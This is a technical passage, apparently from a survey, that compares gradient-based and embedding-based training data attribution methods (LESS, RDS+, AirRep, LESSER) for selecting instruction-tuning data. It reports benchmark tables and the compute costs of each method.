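Attribution scores can also help decide what a model should train on next. Researchers have mostly tested this on instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a language model on requests paired with good answers. In the experiments that introduced LESS, a widely used gradient method, selecting data with gradients worked much better than selecting it with embeddings, but embeddings worked better in two later comparisons.

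The test starts with a large pool of candidate texts and a few examples of the target task. A method scores every candidate against those examples. Researchers then fine-tune a model on the top-scoring candidates and measure how well it does the task. As a baseline, they also train on the same number of random candidates.

A good result shows that the chosen data is useful, but not that the scores are faithful attributions. The model has not yet trained on most of the pool, so the scores predict what the model would learn from a text instead of explaining what it has already learned. As in the backdoor tests, the scores can also rank individual texts wrongly and still do well, as long as the right group comes first. Conversely, a method could estimate every text's individual effect correctly and still choose a poor set by filling it with near-copies of one excellent text.

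### How LESS scores a text

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, adapted TracIn to instruction tuning. They first fine-tune a model for four epochs on a random 5% of the pool and save a checkpoint after each. This warm-up trains only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which consists of pairs of thin matrices added to the frozen weights. For Llama 2 7B, the adapter has 135 million parameters, less than 2% of the model. The score of a candidate text $z$ for a target example $z'$ is

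$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\bigl(\nabla\ell(z';\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\bigr),\qquad \Gamma=\frac{m}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $\theta_i$ are the parameters at checkpoint $i$ and $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in that epoch. Random projection shortens both vectors to 8,192 numbers before the comparison.

The vector $\Gamma$ is the step that the Adam optimizer would take on the candidate. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each parameter's gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, then divides $m$ by $\sqrt{v}$. If one parameter's gradients are usually around 10 and another's around 0.1, a candidate with the gradient $(10, 0.1)$ moves both parameters by about the same amount. A plain gradient step would move the second parameter only a hundredth as far as the first. The target example's gradient doesn't need this rescaling, because it only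 measures how the loss responds to a step.

LESS compares loss gradients of a small adapter, whereas the tangent kernel compares output gradients of the whole network. Xia and colleagues consider the kernel infeasible to compute here. Llama 2 chooses each token from about 32,000 possibilities, and every position in every text would count as a separate input.

Using cosines mattered more than correcting for Adam. A text's loss is an average over its tokens, and long texts tend to have small gradients, so plain inner products favour short texts. For a set of hard reasoning tasks called BBH, the average answer in the selected data was 19 tokens long with inner products and 101 with cosines. Replacing cosines with inner products lowered the fine-tuned model's average score over three tasks from 49.3 to 45.7, slightly below the 46.0 for random data. Leaving out the Adam correction lowered the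 average from 50.5 to 49.7 in a version that used the whole pool for the warm-up.

The main comparison used a selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 texts to fine-tune Llama 2 7B. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and TydiQA consists of questions about passages in several languages.

| Task | Random | BM25 | Last-token embeddings | LESS | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
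| MMLU | 46.5 | 47.6 | 45.0 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| TydiQA | 52.7 | 52.7 | 46.8 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| BBH | 38.9 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 41.5 | 43.2 |

The embeddings, taken from the last token in the final layer, did worse than random selection on all three tasks. One example suggests why. For a Bengali question about a passage, both BM25 and the embeddings retrieved Bengali texts from unrelated tasks, such as detecting hate speech. LESS retrieved an English text that also required finding an answer in a passage.

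Computing the gradients for the pool took 48 hours on one A100 GPU. After that, selecting data for a new task took less than a minute.

### Pooled hidden states and a pool of 5.8 million

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested nine methods, including LESS, on a pool of 5.8 million texts and on a random sample of 200,000 from it. They selected 10,000 texts for each of seven tasks and fully fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each selection.

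Their embedding method, RDS+, takes a weighted average of the final-layer vectors of a text's tokens and compares texts by the cosine similarity of these averages. Later tokens get more weight because, in these models, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. In a text of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. To build the training set, they go through the target examples in turn and add the highest-scoring remaining candidate for each.

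| Task | Random, 200,000 | LESS, 200,000 | RDS+, 200,000 | RDS+, 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.4 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 47.5 |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 16.6 | 21.5 | 20.9 | 33.9 |
| BBH | 40.7 | 41.8 | 42.7 | 42.9 |
| TydiQA | 50.7 | 57.5 | 52.3 | 54.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 27.9 | 19.6 | 31.8 | 32.4 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 80.6 | 84.7 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 33.2 | 37.9 | 42.3 | 53.5 |
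| Average | 42.2 | 44.2 | 46.4 | 50.5 |

The random column gives results for a sample balanced across the pool's sources. Ivison and colleagues did not run LESS on the full pool, because that would have required computing gradients for all 5.8 million texts at three checkpoints. There is therefore no gradient result to compare with the 50.5 in the last column.

By their formulas, scoring 200,000 texts with LESS takes about 30 times as much computation as fine-tuning on the 10,000 chosen, and scoring them with RDS+ takes about 7 times as much. For the full pool, the figures rise to about 870 for LESS and 190 for RDS+. The formula for RDS+ counts two passes of the model over each text, although one seems to be enough, so the real gap between the two methods may be larger.

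At equal total compute, including the compute used for selection, RDS+ clearly beats random selection only when it selects about 326,000 texts or more. Training on a single set of that size, chosen for all seven tasks at once, gave an average score of 50.9, compared with 50.8 for the entire pool and 49.5 for a hand-built mixture of the same size.

### Why the two studies disagree

Most of RDS+'s lead over LESS comes from HumanEval, which has only 148 test problems here. Without it, RDS+ averages 48.9 and LESS 48.4. On the three tasks that Xia and colleagues used, LESS leads 48.7 to 47.3, so the choice of tasks explains part of the disagreement. Ivison and colleagues also report only one run per method, apart from the random baselines.

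Pooling explains only part of the difference between the two studies. When Ivison and colleagues used only the last token, as Xia and colleagues had, the average fell from 46.4 to 45.4, which is still above LESS. Something else, perhaps the data pool or the selection rule, must have made last-token embeddings so poor in the earlier study. The selection rule can have an effect this large. For the set chosen for all seven tasks, taking turns between tasks gave an average of 50.9, while averaging each text's scores across tasks gave 47.9. GSM8K produces higher similarities than AlpacaEval, so maths texts dominate the averaged scores.

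Pool size can also change the ranking of methods. Choosing 10,000 texts from 200,000 takes the top 5%, but choosing them from 5.8 million takes the top 0.2%. A method's biases have a stronger effect in the larger pool because a method that slightly overrates odd texts, for example, has many more of them to choose from. Ivison and colleagues ran six methods besides random selection on both pools, and four of them did worse with the larger one. Of the two text-embedding models, GTR's average rose from 42.1 to 46.4 with the larger pool, while NV-Embed's fell from 42.7 to 41.6. It is unknown whether LESS would have done better or worse with the larger pool.

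RDS+ also works when one model selects the data and another trains on it. Ivison and colleagues tried eight selecting models and eight trained models, and Llama 2 7B was the best selector on average, even though most of the trained models came from other families. They conclude that RDS+ finds generally good data and that the selecting model doesn't need to match the trained one. This is useful for selection, but a faithful attribution should depend on the model it explains. LESS also works across models, but less reliably. Data it chose with Llama 2 7B worked well for Mistral 7B, but data it chose with small Pythia models was no better than randomly chosen data for Llama 2 7B.

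### Simple baselines in DATE-LM

*DATE-LM* tests data selection, the detection of toxic or biased training texts, and tracing facts to training texts. For its fine-tuning test, it selected 10,000 texts from a pool of 200,000 and trained an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B on them. It reports the total compute for selection and training relative to the compute for training on randomly chosen data.

| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Compute |
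|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of three runs | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 1× |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 1× |
| Last-token embeddings | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 | 6× |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 6× |
| Loss gradients, cosine | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 11× |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 11× |

RDS+ does best overall, but the margins are small. The three random runs ranged from 59.4 to 60.9 on MMLU, and no method clearly beat random selection on GSM8K. The embeddings also beat a version of LESS that used only one checkpoint, which is a weaker result than beating the original. When Xia and colleagues made the same change, their average fell from 49.3 to 47.8, a loss of nearly half of LESS's gain over random data.

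The pretraining test selected 100,000 of a million web documents for a model with a billion parameters. Embeddings and gradient cosines practically tied, averaging 47.54 and 47.56 over seven tasks, compared with 46.73 for random data. Repeating a run with another seed changed the average by up to 0.1. A classifier that rates how educational a document is, without using the target examples, reached 47.73, so data can be useful for reasons that have little to do with a particular target.

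For the detection test, *DATE-LM* mixed fewer than 100 unsafe texts into 10,000 harmless ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, embeddings found the unsafe texts almost perfectly, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.989, compared with 0.627 for LESS. Adding about 100 safe answers to similar requests, such as refusals, lowered the scores to 0.585 for embeddings and 0.372 for LESS. Embedding similarity apparently reflected the kind of request more than the harm in the answer. With the smallest Pythia model tested, LESS scored slightly higher than embeddings both with and without the added answers.

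### Training an embedding to predict influence

Embeddings usually come from a model trained for another purpose, such as predicting the next word or finding texts on the same topic. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead trained an embedding for attribution. Their method, AirRep, starts from GTE-Small, a text-embedding model with 30 million parameters.

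AirRep is trained on the results of actual fine-tuning runs. Sun and colleagues drew 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 texts each, fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B on every subset, and recorded its loss on held-out examples. Given two subsets and a held-out example, AirRep learns to give a higher score to the subset that led to the lower loss on that example. Training excludes pairs with nearly equal losses, because the difference may be due to chance.

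Write $e(x)$ for the embedding of a text. AirRep scores a whole subset $S$ as

$$f(x,S)=\sum_{z_i\in S}\alpha_i\,e(x)\cdot e(z_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp|e(x)\cdot e(z_i)|}{\sum_{j}\exp|e(x)\cdot e(z_j)|}.$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ are largest for the texts most relevant to $x$, and they reduce the double counting of copies. If three texts have inner products of 2, 0 and 0 with the test example, the subset's score is 1.57. Replacing one of the unrelated texts with a copy of the relevant one raises the score only to 1.87, whereas a plain sum would double.

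Sun and colleagues measured the LDS on four datasets held out from AirRep's training. LoGra is an influence function that projects and whitens loss gradients and scales them to length 1.

| Method | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirRep | 0.211 | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.461 | 0.262 |
| LoGra | 0.198 | 0.124 | 0.149 | 0.268 | 0.185 |
| LESS | 0.164 | 0.096 | 0.130 | 0.256 | 0.162 |
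| GTE-Small, before attribution training | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.268 | 0.077 |
| The model's last-layer embeddings | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.119 | 0.039 |

Before training, GTE-Small had almost no predictive value on the first three datasets. After training, it beat the gradient methods on all four, though only narrowly on FLAN and Tulu. When ordinary averaging replaced the weights $\alpha_i$, the trained encoder's average score was 0.198, about the same as LoGra's, so most of AirRep's lead over the gradient methods comes from the way it combines texts. Adding similar weights to LoGra or to the untrained GTE-Small helped only slightly.

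This is good evidence that ordinary embeddings do poorly largely because of what they were trained for, since AirRep is also an embedding, with only 384 numbers per text. But AirRep needs training data that covers the relevant differences. In a test of whether the top-ranked text had the same safety label as the test example, GTE-Small without AirRep's additional training was right 90.6% of the time, and AirRep was right 87.2% of the time. Sun and colleagues suggest that AirRep had seen too little harmful text to learn that distinction.

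A method can apparently be good at selecting data but poor at predicting how results will differ between random training sets. In the table, last-layer embeddings barely predict the results of retraining, with an LDS of 0.039, yet a pooled version of them selected the best data in the experiments of Ivison and colleagues. The models and pooling differ, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. In the selection test that Sun and colleagues ran on FLAN, the gradient methods LESS and LoGra did better than GTE-Small, and AirRep did about as well as they did.

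An AirRep encoder trained on runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model also predicted the behaviour of Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters about as well as the best gradient methods did. It gives the same scores for all of them, so it must rely on patterns the models share. It can't be used to explain why two models trained on the same texts behave differently without being retrained for each one.

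Once trained, AirRep processes texts about 80 times faster than LoGra and stores about a fiftieth as much data. Sun and colleagues estimate that the time saved makes up for AirRep's training time at around 475,000 texts, when both methods have used 5.6 GPU hours. That estimate is for a small version of AirRep, trained on about 100,000 examples, which matches a weaker version of LoGra. The full version was trained on 10 million examples, so it would have to process far more texts to make up for its training time.

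### Results from 2026

Newer work has improved both kinds of score. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) reduces the dimension of hidden-state embeddings before comparing them. Its better variant beat RDS+ by 1.36 percentage points when selecting 70,000 texts from a pool of 2 million, and by 1.54 points when selecting 100,000. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) combines gradients with semantic similarity. Fine-tuning on its top 5% of texts beat fine-tuning on a random 5% by 2.11 points for Llama 2 7B, but by only 1.04 for the newer Qwen3-4B-Base. For the Qwen model, even the random 5% gave better results than the full dataset. If more capable models gain less from this kind of fine-tuning, it will be harder to tell selection methods apart by their results.

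Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *LESSER* that gradients of the output layer alone select data about as well as full gradients. Computing the output layer's gradient needs no backward pass, so extracting these features took 9.7 times less computation for supervised fine-tuning and 3.0 times less for reinforcement learning. As in a classifier, the inner product of two such gradients multiplies the similarity of the final embeddings by a factor for the model's errors, but in a language model these products are summed over all pairs of token positions. For data selection, much of what a full gradient adds to an embedding may therefore be this error factor rather than the terms for earlier layers. In the retraining tests of image classifiers and BERT, however, last-layer features did far worse than gradients of the whole network.
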